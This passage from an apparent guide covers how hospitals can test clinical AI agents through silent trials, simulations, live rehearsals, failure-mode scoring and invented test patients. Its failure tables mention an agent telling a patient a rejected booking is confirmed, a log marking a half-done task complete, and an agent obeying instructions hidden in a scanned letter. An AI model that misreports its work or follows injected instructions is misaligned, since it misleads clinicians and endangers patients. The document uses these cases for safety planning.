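A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a model can have a high AUROC and still raise far too many alarms at the cut-off the hospital uses.

In development, the model reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of its original data set of 1,643 kidneys. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged 92% of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly cleared 69% of those that did not. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it silently on 523 new kidneys from 150 children, counting a kidney again each time it was scanned. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney, including all 387 that did not need surgery.

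The team looked for differences between the old patients and the new ones. The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUROC was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the usual preparation steps did not remove the difference. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC on the same 523 kidneys rose to 0.85.

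That figure alone would be weak evidence of a repair, because the team had searched for the fix on the same data that exposed the fault. So they retrained the model on both data sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 further kidneys, a much better test, where it reached 0.91. But at the chosen cut-off the model still flagged 46% of the kidneys that did not need surgery. It flagged about 73 of the 75 blocked kidneys and 293 of the 636 others, so only about one alarm in five was right.

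A live rehearsal would have been a poor way to find this fault. Staff rehearsing with one invented baby would have seen one wrong alarm and had no reason to suspect that every other baby would set it off too. The silent trial showed the pattern because it covered 150 real patients.

Kwong and colleagues also timed the software and surveyed families, 68% of whom supported using AI in their child's care. Few silent trials look that far beyond accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what was clinically true at the time, and the papers paid relatively little attention to how people would work with the tool. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*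 (2026) adds that hospitals have no formal guidelines for running these trials. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that a silent trial can also test how a tool fits into the workflow. They have formed an international group to write guidance.

Even a well-designed silent trial cannot show how staff react to an AI's output, because they don't see it. When a British hospital team ran a chest X-ray system silently, the design removed any risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* rightly describes this as a safety benefit, but it also meant the team could not learn how prone its radiologists were to that bias.

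### Why an agent is harder to test silently

A silent trial works well for a predictor because hiding the prediction leaves the patient's course unchanged. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial on 1,052 admissions, in which a model predicted each child's length of stay on admission and researchers later compared the prediction with the actual stay. The model had no further steps to take after each prediction, and the researchers could learn the actual stay whether or not anyone had seen the prediction.

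An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. Suppose the hospital runs the discharge agent silently and blocks its attempt to book a follow-up appointment. The agent's next task is to message the patient with the date, but no appointment exists. If the trial stops there, the hospital learns nothing about the message. If the software returns a false confirmation, as MedAgentBench does, the agent may check the clinic's calendar, find nothing and try to book again. The hospital then can't tell whether the agent tends to make double bookings or was responding sensibly to the false confirmation.

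Engineers could instead let the agent write to a private copy of the record. The agent's actions would stay consistent with each other for a while, but the ward would carry on using the real record. If the agent booked an appointment for Tuesday in the copy, a clerk who saw no appointment in the real record might book one for Thursday. From then on, the agent would be working from a record that didn't match the one staff were using. The copy would also lack people's responses to the agent's actions, such as a pharmacist querying an order or a patient phoning about a confusing message.

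The silent trial is still worth running for the agent's first steps. With 8 discharges a day and 10 orders per discharge, four weeks would yield 2,240 draft orders to compare with what clinicians ordered. The hospital could also count how often a medication list changes between the agent's reading at 9 a.m. and the approval at noon. This would measure how often the danger arises, but not how often a doctor would miss it.

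Comparing the drafts with clinicians' orders requires care because the clinicians may be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI and people extracted the same quality measures from hospital records. Human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements.

### Simulation centres and live rehearsals

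In a simulation centre, unlike in a silent trial, real clinicians use the agent, ideally in a training copy of the hospital's own EHR. The patients, the room and the workload are artificial. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends this general kind of testing after the silent phase, to check whether users understand the system and its controls and whether it encourages automation bias or adds to their work.

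The main advantage of bench tests is control. Organisers can give twenty doctors the same wrong draft, show half of them a different approval screen and compare how many in each group catch the error. Researchers have studied clinicians' responses to planted errors this way, mostly with AI that only advises. But doctors will probably catch more errors in a quiet room than on the ward, and a bench test can't expose faults in the ward itself.

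In a live rehearsal, only the patient and the failure are staged, so the ward's interruptions and the connections between its software systems are real. This is the safest way to find out what happens in the hospital after the agent makes an error, such as where a wrong booking appears, who receives the reminder, who notices the mistake and whether anyone knows how to cancel the booking. A rehearsal can't show how often the agent would make that error by itself, because the organisers staged it. It also can't show whether patients fare better with the agent.

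### Supervised live use

Once the agent is used in the care of real patients, the test conditions are fully realistic, but its failures can harm those patients. Hospitals can limit that harm by having a clinician approve each action, restricting what the agent may do and keeping a tested way to work without it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria that the organisation sets in advance.

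Supervised use can reveal problems that nobody thought to rehearse. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after its development. One recorded a probable case of automation bias, and another described extra work for staff after technical failures. A hospital can measure the effect on patients only during supervised use, and it needs a sound comparison to do so. As Poursoltan and colleagues point out, if an alert prompts staff to prevent an emergency, the model can look wrong because the emergency it predicted never happens.

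If doctors change few of the agent's drafts, the drafts may be good or the doctors may not be reading them. Nobody knows how many mistakes the doctors missed unless someone independently checks a sample of the drafts they approved.

### Matching the question to the method

| Question | Method to try first | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent refuse unsafe requests, and does it do so every time? | Bench test with many repeated runs | Whether staff would catch a failure |
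| Can someone get round its access limits? | Bench test by security specialists | How staff would respond to an attack |
| Does it work on this hospital's current data? | Silent trial | How staff would use the output |
| How often does a record change between draft and approval? | Silent trial | Whether the approver would notice |
| Do its later steps go wrong after it has acted? | Bench test that carries out the actions | How people would change the sequence |
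| Which approval screen helps doctors catch more errors? | Simulation centre | Whether the advantage lasts on a busy ward |
| Where does a wrong order or message go, and who stops it? | Live rehearsal | How often the agent makes the error |
| Can the ward switch the agent off and carry on? | Live rehearsal | How staff would cope with a long outage |
| Do patients fare better or worse? | Supervised live use with a comparison group | Rare harms, unless the numbers are large |

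Hospitals will sometimes move through this list out of order. They may return to bench tests after adopting a new model or changing the agent's instructions, and they may add a bench test when something unexpected happens on the ward.

A live rehearsal uses a lot of staff time for each observation. Suppose five ward staff spend 45 minutes on a scenario and its debriefing, and three organisers each spend four hours preparing, running and writing up the exercise. That is almost 16 hours of work, enough time for clinicians to review about 190 drafts from a silent trial at five minutes each.

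Reviewing the drafts is a better use of time when the hospital mainly wants to know how often the agent is wrong. A rehearsal is premature while the agent is still failing bench tests, or if the vendor will replace the approval screen next month. It adds little for an agent that only shortens notes for a reader who has the originals open, since a few users in a meeting room could find most of the problems. And if nobody has the authority to change the agent or delay its go-live, ward staff would spend their time finding faults that the hospital has already decided to accept.

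## Mapping the workflow and choosing which failures to rehearse

A live rehearsal takes so much staff time that a hospital can rehearse only a few of the ways its agent might fail. To choose them, it needs a map of the work, a list of what could go wrong at each step and a way to rank that list. Hospitals have analysed other processes this way for more than twenty years. Studies suggest that teams map the work fairly well but miss many of the possible failures.

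### Drawing the map

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, introduced its version of this analysis in 2001. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) describes a team of six to ten people who diagram a process, number its main steps, letter the smaller steps within each, and then visit the workplace to check the diagram. The team includes someone who knows the work well and someone who doesn't, since an outsider is more likely to question accepted habits. For an agent, the team also needs an engineer who can say exactly which parts of the record the agent reads, and when.

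The visit matters because practice may differ from written procedure. A policy might require a pharmacist to check every take-home prescription, while the ward's pharmacist leaves at four and evening discharges go out unchecked. For the discharge agent on the invented 28-bed ward, the map might look like this:

| Step | Who or what does it | Reads | Writes | Who checks | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
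| 1. Reconcile medicines | Agent, 9 a.m. | Home medicines, ward drug chart | Draft take-home list | Doctor, at step 3 | The patient may go home on an old dose |
| 2. Draft orders | Agent | Draft list, results, notes | About 10 draft orders | Doctor, at step 3 | A wrong order takes effect |
| 3. Approve orders | Covering doctor, noon | Approval screen | Signed orders | Pharmacist, for medicines only | A forgotten referral stays forgotten |
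| 4. Book follow-up | Agent | Clinic calendar | Appointment | Nobody | The patient has no appointment, or two |
| 5. Send instructions | Agent | Drafts and booking | Message to the patient | Nobody | The patient follows wrong advice |
| 6. Arrange equipment | Agent, therapist, supplier | Therapist's note | Equipment order | Nobody | The patient gets home before the wheelchair |
| 7. Go through the medicines | Ward nurse | Medicine box, printed list | Signature | Patient or relative | The last chance to catch an error on the ward passes |

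The map shows that the doctor's approval covers only the orders the agent drafted. If the agent omits a referral, nothing on the approval screen indicates that it is missing.

The equipment step involves the most work that is easy to overlook. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people who develop, install or use healthcare AI. One described ordering a wheelchair, which requires nurses, doctors and administrators to pass forms to one another, and someone to check the patient's insurance and whether a wheelchair is available. DeRosier and colleagues list seven steps for getting equipment into a patient's home: obtain the clinicians' order, check that the home can take the equipment, find a local supplier, send the order, schedule delivery before the patient arrives, set the equipment up, and teach the caregivers to use it. An agent that drafts and sends the order has done only two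 of these steps, but its log might show the task as complete.

The team must also decide where the map ends. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. The map covered only the steps under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but two groups of staff hardly mentioned it when they used the map to look for risks. One group asked whether patients understood their treatment, then set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

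A discharge map that ends when the patient leaves the ward would similarly omit the family doctor, the community pharmacy and the patient reading the message at home. But mapping everything would overwhelm the team. DeRosier and colleagues mention a hospital that planned to analyse all medication dispensing, realised how large the task was and limited the analysis to oral medicines. For the discharge agent, the team would do better to map one common kind of discharge through to the patient's home than to cover every kind only within the ward.

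### Scoring the failures

The VA's method is called Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA). A failure mode is a way in which a step can fail to do what it is for. The team lists the failure modes of each step and scores them with the scales in the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*, a course handout. For harm to patients, the scales are roughly as follows:

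| Score | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Catastrophic: death or major permanent loss of function | Frequent: several times a year |
| 3 | Major: lasting reduction in function, need for surgery, or a longer stay for three or more patients | Occasional: several times in one to two years |
| 2 | Moderate: a longer stay or more care for one or two patients | Uncommon: sometime in two to five years |
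| 1 | Minor: no injury and no extra care | Remote: sometime in five to thirty years |

The hazard score is the product of the two numbers, so it runs from 1 to 16:

hazard score = severity × likelihood

The team then works through a short decision tree. It drops any failure that scores below 8, unless the step is a "single point weakness", meaning that its failure would bring down the whole process or harm someone. For each remaining failure, the team asks whether an effective safeguard already exists and whether the failure is so obvious that staff would notice it in time. If either answer is yes, the team stops analyzing that failure. Otherwise it looks for causes and remedies.

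HFMEA handles rare but lethal failures better than the New York cardiac arrest programme's threshold, which excluded failures that scored 8. In HFMEA, a catastrophic failure rated uncommon scores 8 and is kept. One rated remote scores only 4, but is still kept if it is a single point weakness with no effective safeguard and staff would not notice it in time.

The likelihood scale works less well for software that acts all day. At 80 drafts a day, the discharge agent produces 29,200 a year. An error in one draft per 10,000 would occur about three times a year, which counts as frequent. An error in one draft per 100 would occur 292 times a year and get the same score. The team should write the expected number of errors beside the score, using results from a silent trial if it has them.

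When the team asks whether a failure already has an effective safeguard, it is safer to treat a human check as unproven until someone has measured what share of errors it catches. For example, the team could reasonably count a doctor's approval of every order as an effective safeguard, but it would then drop every wrong order from the analysis, and the ward would never rehearse the check it relies on most.

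### Looking for unsafe actions

HFMEA covers how each step might fail, but in the example of the outdated prescription, every part did its job. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is better suited to such cases. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of component failures. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* adds that it covers unsafe interactions between working components.

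An STPA team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, with actions running one way and feedback the other. It then asks whether each action could be dangerous in any of four ways. For the agent's message to the patient, the answers might be:

- **Missing:** the patient goes home without instructions.
- **Given when it should not be:** the message goes to a patient whose discharge the doctor has cancelled.
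- **Badly timed:** the message goes out before the doctor corrects a dose.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** reminders about a drug continue after the doctor has stopped it.

The team next works out how each unsafe action could happen. The covering doctor, for example, approves the old dose because no feedback shows that the chart has changed. The team also looks for correct actions that never take effect, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes. For example, the agent may send the right booking request, but the clinic's system may fail to record it.

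Radiotherapy departments have used STPA in settings with a similar mix of people and software. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes a team that mapped the flow of data and control between several vendors' systems, starting before the first treatment and continuing through the first year of use. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted tools for safety analysis and identifies hazards such as unlogged calls to the AI model and reports emailed before errors are resolved. It predicts these hazards but does not count how often they occur.

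Neither study shows that STPA would find more of a clinical agent's failures than HFMEA. A hospital that already uses HFMEA could keep its map and scores and ask the four STPA questions about everything the agent writes or sends.

### Ways an agent can fail

In their review, Fan and colleagues list 11 main failure modes of medical agents, with the stage at which each arises and ways to reduce it. These include invented or omitted content, misuse of tools, outdated evidence, hidden instructions, unauthorised actions and automation bias. Fan and colleagues also note that failures can combine. For example, a hidden instruction may cause an agent to misuse a tool, and a clinician may then accept the result out of automation bias.

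The list is a good starting point, but its categories are mostly based on how the AI works. It has no separate entries for acting on the wrong patient, duplicating an order, losing a task between departments or going offline, so a hospital has to add these from its own workflow map.

The map should also include permissions. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Otter meeting agent that joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario in 2024 through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The agent appears to have worked as designed. A map with a column for what the agent writes, and to whom, would have exposed the problem.

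But a hospital can map only the agents it knows about. Bettelheim cites a survey of 250 healthcare security and AI officials in which 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, a digital security company that benefits from such worries. It also found agentic AI in production at 28% of organisations, far above the 3% of health systems in the BRG report, presumably because the samples and definitions differ. Even if the true figures are much lower, the mapping team should ask ward staff which tools they already use.

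| Failure | Example at discharge | Documented case or nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The agent drafts orders from the record of another patient with the same surname | A human error at the Royal Brompton, where a child received another patient's blood |
| Outdated data | The prescription keeps a dose that the ward doctor has since halved | Fan and colleagues list outdated evidence among the main failure modes |
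| Omitted or duplicated order | The agent leaves out a blood test, or books a visit that a clerk has already booked | One of the interviewees of Aránguiz Dias and colleagues called a missing drug dose "immediately dangerous" |
| Tool failure reported as success | The clinic's system rejects a booking, but the agent tells the patient it is confirmed | The MedAgentBench benchmark returns a success message for orders it never places |
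| Instructions hidden in a document | A scanned letter contains text telling the agent to send records to an outside address | In tests that Fan and colleagues cite, instructions hidden in medical images misled several AI models |
| Task handed to nobody | The agent sends the wheelchair order and nobody arranges delivery | The interviewee's account of how many people a wheelchair order involves |
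| Outage | The agent goes offline with several discharges half done | The VA told all its facilities to analyse their backup plans for a failure of the bar-code medication system |
| Permission too wide | An agent that only needs to book visits can also cancel them | The Ontario meeting agent |

The Ontario incident is the only case in the table where an AI tool did harm in a working hospital. The other rows come from human errors, tests, interviews and contingency planning, so they show what could plausibly happen but not how often it does.

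### When several agents share the work

A hospital may divide a discharge among several agents. Suppose one agent prescribes a blood thinner that requires a blood test within a week. A second books the follow-up visit for three weeks later, the clinic's usual interval, and a third sends the patient the details of both. Each agent has completed its task, but none was responsible for checking that the plan made sense.

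Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this kind of problem on a medical example. They asked AI agents to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 invented patient records to work from, and the researchers tested each program on 100 more, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. They couldn't meet both, because treating only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445.

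In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

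The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix the harm they found. Across all the models, the single agents' average advantage was 24 points, which fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This analysis is only suggestive, because the researchers observed those behaviours and did not assign them.

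The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A hospital that adds a second agent to check the first should not assume that the check will reliably catch safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. With this combination, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team.

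Srinivasan and colleagues studied software-building agents with deliberately conflicting goals and used only Anthropic's models, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown. The effect also varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A bench test of one agent, or of a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will handle discharges. If the workflow uses several agents, the map needs a row for each handover and the name of a person responsible for the whole discharge.

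### Scoring the discharge agent

The ward discharges about 2,920 patients a year. For this example, assume that a doctor approves an outdated dose in 1 discharge in 500, or about six a year, and that 1 booking in 2,000 fails unnoticed, or about three every two years. One patient in ten needs equipment, and 1 in 50 of those deliveries goes missing, or about six a year. The other likelihoods are guesses, as they often would be before deployment.

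| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Result of the decision tree | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves an outdated dose | 3 | 4 | 12 | Continue: the approval check is unproven | Live rehearsal |
| Booking fails but the agent reports success | 3 | 3 | 9 | Continue: nobody checks | Live rehearsal |
| Long outage stops the agent at midday | 3 | 3 | 9 | Stop: staff would notice | Separate outage drill |
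| Nobody arranges delivery of a wheelchair | 2 | 4 | 8 | Continue: nobody is responsible | Live rehearsal |
| Agent drafts from the wrong patient's record | 4 | 2 | 8 | Stop: software locks the agent to one record | Bench test of the lock |
| Agent obeys an instruction hidden in a letter | 4 | 1 | 4 | Continue: single point weakness | Bench test by security specialists |

Of the four failures run through the decision tree, the hidden instruction belongs in a bench test, as security flaws generally do. The outdated dose, the false booking and the missing wheelchair belong in the live rehearsal because they depend on what people notice and whom they call. The outdated dose scenario could also include the message the agent has already sent to the patient.

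The outage shows a weakness in the tree. Staff would certainly notice that the agent had stopped, but they might not know which of the day's eight discharges were half finished. The VA evidently thought outages were worth studying, since a backup plan was the first topic it set for all its facilities. A hospital should override the tree and practise an outage as well, though a separate drill may be enough.

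### What the scores leave out

The scores look more exact than they are. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object to multiplying such numbers because a 4 on these scales ranks above a 2 without being twice as bad. They were criticising the older industrial method, which multiplies three scores, but the objection also applies to HFMEA. In the discharge example, a wheelchair that arrives late and orders based on the wrong patient's record both score 8. Teams can use the scores to draw up a shortlist but shouldn't rely on them to rank the failures on it.

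Different people also give different scores. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two groups analysed the same process. The groups drew similar maps, but only a few risks appeared on both lists, and the groups disagreed about how severe those were. As a simple precaution, team members can score separately before they discuss the results. If changing one score by a single point would remove a failure from the shortlist, the team should review that failure. For example, rating a missed appointment as moderate would reduce the false booking's score from 9 to 6. The false booking would then stay on the shortlist only because the agent alone makes the booking, which makes the step a single point weakness.

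A more serious problem is that teams can't score failures they haven't thought of. Shebl and colleagues checked 22 incidents, reported by hospital staff over three years, against two teams' analyses of how their hospitals used two antibiotics. The teams had anticipated 13 of the incidents. Of the nine they missed, seven involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result for lung radiotherapy at a British centre, where the local analysis missed 13 of 38 incidents.

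The London warfarin study gives a rough idea of how many risks a team may miss. Potts and colleagues ran two workshops on the same day, with different staff from the same professions. One group used HFMEA for six hours and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a method based on asking "what if?" at each step, and listed 61. The two lists shared only about 23 risks, counting partial matches as half.

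The researchers used this overlap to estimate the total, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next:

estimated total = (72 + 1) × (61 + 1) ÷ (shared risks + 1) − 1

The formula gives an estimated total of about 190 risks. Together the workshops had listed about 110 different ones, so roughly 80 would be missing from both lists. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the workshops were independent and that every risk was equally easy to find, whereas the workshops shared a map and facilitators and both groups would tend to think of the obvious risks. Neither group mentioned that the electronic record might not match the paper record that patients keep. That risk is very similar to the discharge agent's problem of a message that disagrees with the medicine box.

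Incident reports, complaints, silent trial logs and staff who work nights and weekends, when fewer people are there to catch a mistake, can help identify some of the problems a workshop misses. Potts and colleagues also advise recording issues that seem out of scope and reviewing the record regularly, which might have kept the question of patients' understanding from being dropped. Organisers can also find unlisted problems during the rehearsal if they include at least one ordinary discharge with no planted error and watch for them.

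## Building the test setting with invented patients and limited system access

Once a hospital has chosen which failures to rehearse, it can run the agent in a copy of the EHR or add test patients, meaning invented patient records, to the live EHR. In a copy, the agent can place orders and book visits without affecting real care, but the copy may lack the connections, permissions, delays and workload that cause some failures. The live EHR has all of these, but a test order can travel through its connections to a real pharmacy.

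### A copy or the live system

Some hospitals keep several versions of their EHR. *Reconciling Allergy Information in the Electronic Health Record After a Drug Challenge* describes using a testing version with invented patients, a staging version with real patients' data, and the live system. The staging version discarded all changes the next day. This reset works for a rehearsal that fits into one shift, but it would erase a follow-up booking before anyone could see whether the clinic's reminder went out.

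*Evaluating the utility and challenges associated with “unknown” and fictional patients* (Rogers, Blau and Krasowski, 2024) notes that such copies cannot exactly mimic the live system. One reason, according to *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening*, is that a developer's test system may handle data formats and queries differently from the hospital's EHR. The workload also differs, since the covering doctor on the invented ward faces about 80 drafts at noon but would find only 10 in a copy with a single test patient. The organisers can narrow this gap by loading seven more invented discharges.

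The main danger of testing in the live system is that someone acts on a test order. NursingCenter's *Standardizing Drug Infusions* (2020) describes how a state inspector asked an emergency nurse to show how the hospital obtains alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, for stroke patients. The nurse admitted a test patient and ordered the drug. But several hospitals shared the EHR, and the nurse had accidentally admitted the test patient to the wrong hospital. That hospital's pharmacy received the order while a real stroke patient was in its emergency department, but the prescriber caught the error before it reached the patient.

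Test orders can also leave the hospital. Surescripts (2016), which runs an electronic prescribing network, found that prescribers had sent test prescriptions to real pharmacies. It warned that a pharmacist might not be able to tell whether a prescription was meant to be dispensed or had been sent only to check insurance cover.

Rogers and colleagues found 910 fictional patients in the live EHR at the University of Iowa's hospitals. Such patients can set off laboratory alerts about late results, trigger reports to public health authorities, enter billing queues and distort research data. The system credited the laboratory director with test orders, so the director briefly ranked among the institution's most productive doctors.

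Hospitals and advisers disagree about whether to accept these risks. NursingCenter recommends keeping test patients out of the live system, and hospital policy required the gonorrhoea project to do so. *Five Strategies for a Safer EHR Modernization Journey*, on the VA's EHR, recommends testing with many users in a close copy of the live system until they find no more serious safety problems, and then with a few users in the live system. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes a cautious way to test live, in which a new alert ran silently for about 24 hours while the team checked it on real and test patients.

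The same order makes sense for an agent. Ward staff can hold the first rehearsals at their usual computers, logged in to a copy of the live system. The hospital would then need test patients in the live system only to test what depends on a real connection, such as whether the clinic's software reports a failed booking.

### The precedent in medication ordering

Many American hospitals already test their installed software with invented patients. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals, runs a test in which hospitals enter dangerous medication orders and record whether the ordering system warns the prescriber. Under the group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025), a hospital sets up 9 to 13 test patients in its live system or in a copy that mirrors it exactly. Someone who regularly prescribes there enters each order, notes any warning and cancels the order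 before starting the next. If the hospital uses its live system, it must tell the relevant departments so that nobody fills the orders or bills for them.

Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, explain that almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders that should cause no warning. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on these, which discourages them from simply claiming that every order set off an alert. The score is a simple fraction:

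score = dangerous orders that triggered the correct warning ÷ dangerous orders that the system let the prescriber enter or should have stopped

Leapfrog leaves out drugs that the hospital does not stock. Average scores rose over ten years, but unevenly:

| Type of check | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses | 69.8% | 85.6% |
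| Advanced checks, such as laboratory results and diagnoses | 29.6% | 46.1% |

In 2018, the average system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. Catching the outdated dose in the discharge example requires an advanced check, because the dose is dangerous only given the new kidney result. The trend is hard to interpret, since the number of participating hospitals grew from 157 to 1,812. Classen and colleagues suspect that hospitals that volunteer care more about safety, so the national average may be worse.

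More recent scores average about 75%, meaning that about 75% of dangerous orders set off a warning, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports a higher figure, 90% in 2025, up from 66% in 2018, but this is the share of hospitals that met the group's medication-ordering standard.

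For anyone buying an agent, the test's most useful result is that a product can score much higher before installation than it does in hospitals. Co and colleagues ran one version of the test on Medi-Span, a commercial drug-checking product, before any hospital had installed it, and it scored 94%. Hospitals that used Medi-Span averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24% to 100%. For drugs that are unsafe with a patient's diagnosis, the product scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 36%.

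The comparison somewhat favors the product, because the researchers switched on every alert. Hospitals switch some off on purpose, since staff who see too many warnings start to ignore them. Some of the researchers also work for the product's maker. But in 2024, Co and colleagues reported a similar spread among 16 hospitals in one health system, which scored from 26% to 89% with the same EHR and drug-checking suppliers. This makes local configuration the most likely explanation. A vendor's results, or a successful rehearsal at a sister hospital, are therefore a poor substitute for testing an agent where it will be used.

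Prescribers can ignore warnings, so a Leapfrog score is not a catch rate. Its link to actual harm is also uncertain. Co and colleagues cite earlier research in which preventable drug harm fell by 43% for every 5% rise in score. At that rate, the improvement between 2009 and 2018 would have cut such harm by nearly three-quarters. That is hard to believe, so the better-scoring hospitals in that research probably differed in other ways too.

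Co and colleagues recommend testing AI tools for medication ordering in a similar way at least once a year. The hospital would have the agent draft the dangerous orders and check where the warnings appear. A warning appears on the doctor's screen when a doctor types the order, but if an agent drafts it, the warning might not appear until approval, or might appear only in the agent's log. The hospital would have to write its own orders or get written permission, because Leapfrog licenses its test only for its own survey.

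### Inventing the patients

A test patient needs a believable record because software may act on any field in it. The Iowa hospitals used to give every unidentified adult a birth date of 1 January 1910. One real patient, a woman who looked between 30 and 40, urgently needed blood after a car crash. An automatic dispenser used her recorded age of 112 and released a blood type that the hospital avoids giving to women who could still become pregnant. A careless placeholder in a test record could mislead an agent in the same way, and the organisers might then blame the agent for their own mistake.

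The organisers also have to add data to the record at the right time. In the outdated-dose scenario, the agent must read the medication list at 9 a.m., before the kidney result arrives at 10:30. If the organisers load both beforehand, the agent may read the result and draft the correct dose. They also have to refresh the dates before each session, as the gonorrhoea project often did by hand because its rules depended on timing. The Leapfrog instructions suggest having registration, laboratory and nursing staff each enter their own part of the record, which also tests the connections between their systems.

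Messages from patients are harder to invent than laboratory results. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test platform at Johns Hopkins University that uses 6,941 real requests for medical advice from 497 patient accounts. An AI model identifies who wrote each message, sorts it, judges its urgency and drafts a reply. Everything stays inside the university's firewall, with no connection to the live EHR.

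The platform exposed some typical errors. When patients mentioned a spouse, the model sometimes concluded that the spouse had written the message. Some replies were long and generic and missed the patient's concern. Clinicians who reviewed the platform asked for more information about each patient because they found the replies hard to judge without it. Gleason and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy or the effect on staff workload. In a check, their masking software missed 4 of about 82 names and other identifying details, so they continued to treat every message as private. More people would see the messages in a live rehearsal, so writing new ones based on the same problems would be safer.

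The Johns Hopkins platform replays old messages, but an agent that holds conversations needs someone to answer it. *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage* (Rashidian, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient simulator that can do this. The researchers turned 519 real, de-identified medical visits into case descriptions, and a language model played each patient while an AI system asked about symptoms. They instructed the model to keep to the description, fill gaps plausibly and avoid medical jargon. Two clinicians reviewed the conversations, and both judged the simulated patient consistent with its description in 97.7% of cases.

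A simulated patient can be consistent without being realistic, since real patients contradict themselves, forget what they take and bring up unrelated matters such as parking. Rashidian and colleagues also left out psychological complaints and follow-up visits, even though questions after discharge resemble follow-up visits more than first consultations. The simulator's advantage is that it could generate hundreds of questions about a discharge message to test an agent before the hospital pays for any actors.

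Actors are most useful when an agent speaks to patients. In *The impact of electronic health records on the ordering of medical tests*, professional actors gave 26 emergency doctors the same histories while showing the stress of real emergency patients. In one scenario, an actor complained of mild hip pain while old scans in the record showed a widened aorta, the body's main artery, which pointed to a much more serious diagnosis. To rehearse such a case, organisers have to write the actor's story and the test record together.

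An actor on the phone can mishear a dose, interrupt, start crying or hand the phone to a relative. Munjal Shah, who runs the voice-agent company Hippocratic AI, said on NEJM AI's podcast that in one hospice-related use, the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed. Reviewers could easily miss such a failure when reading transcripts from a text simulator.

### Containing the agent

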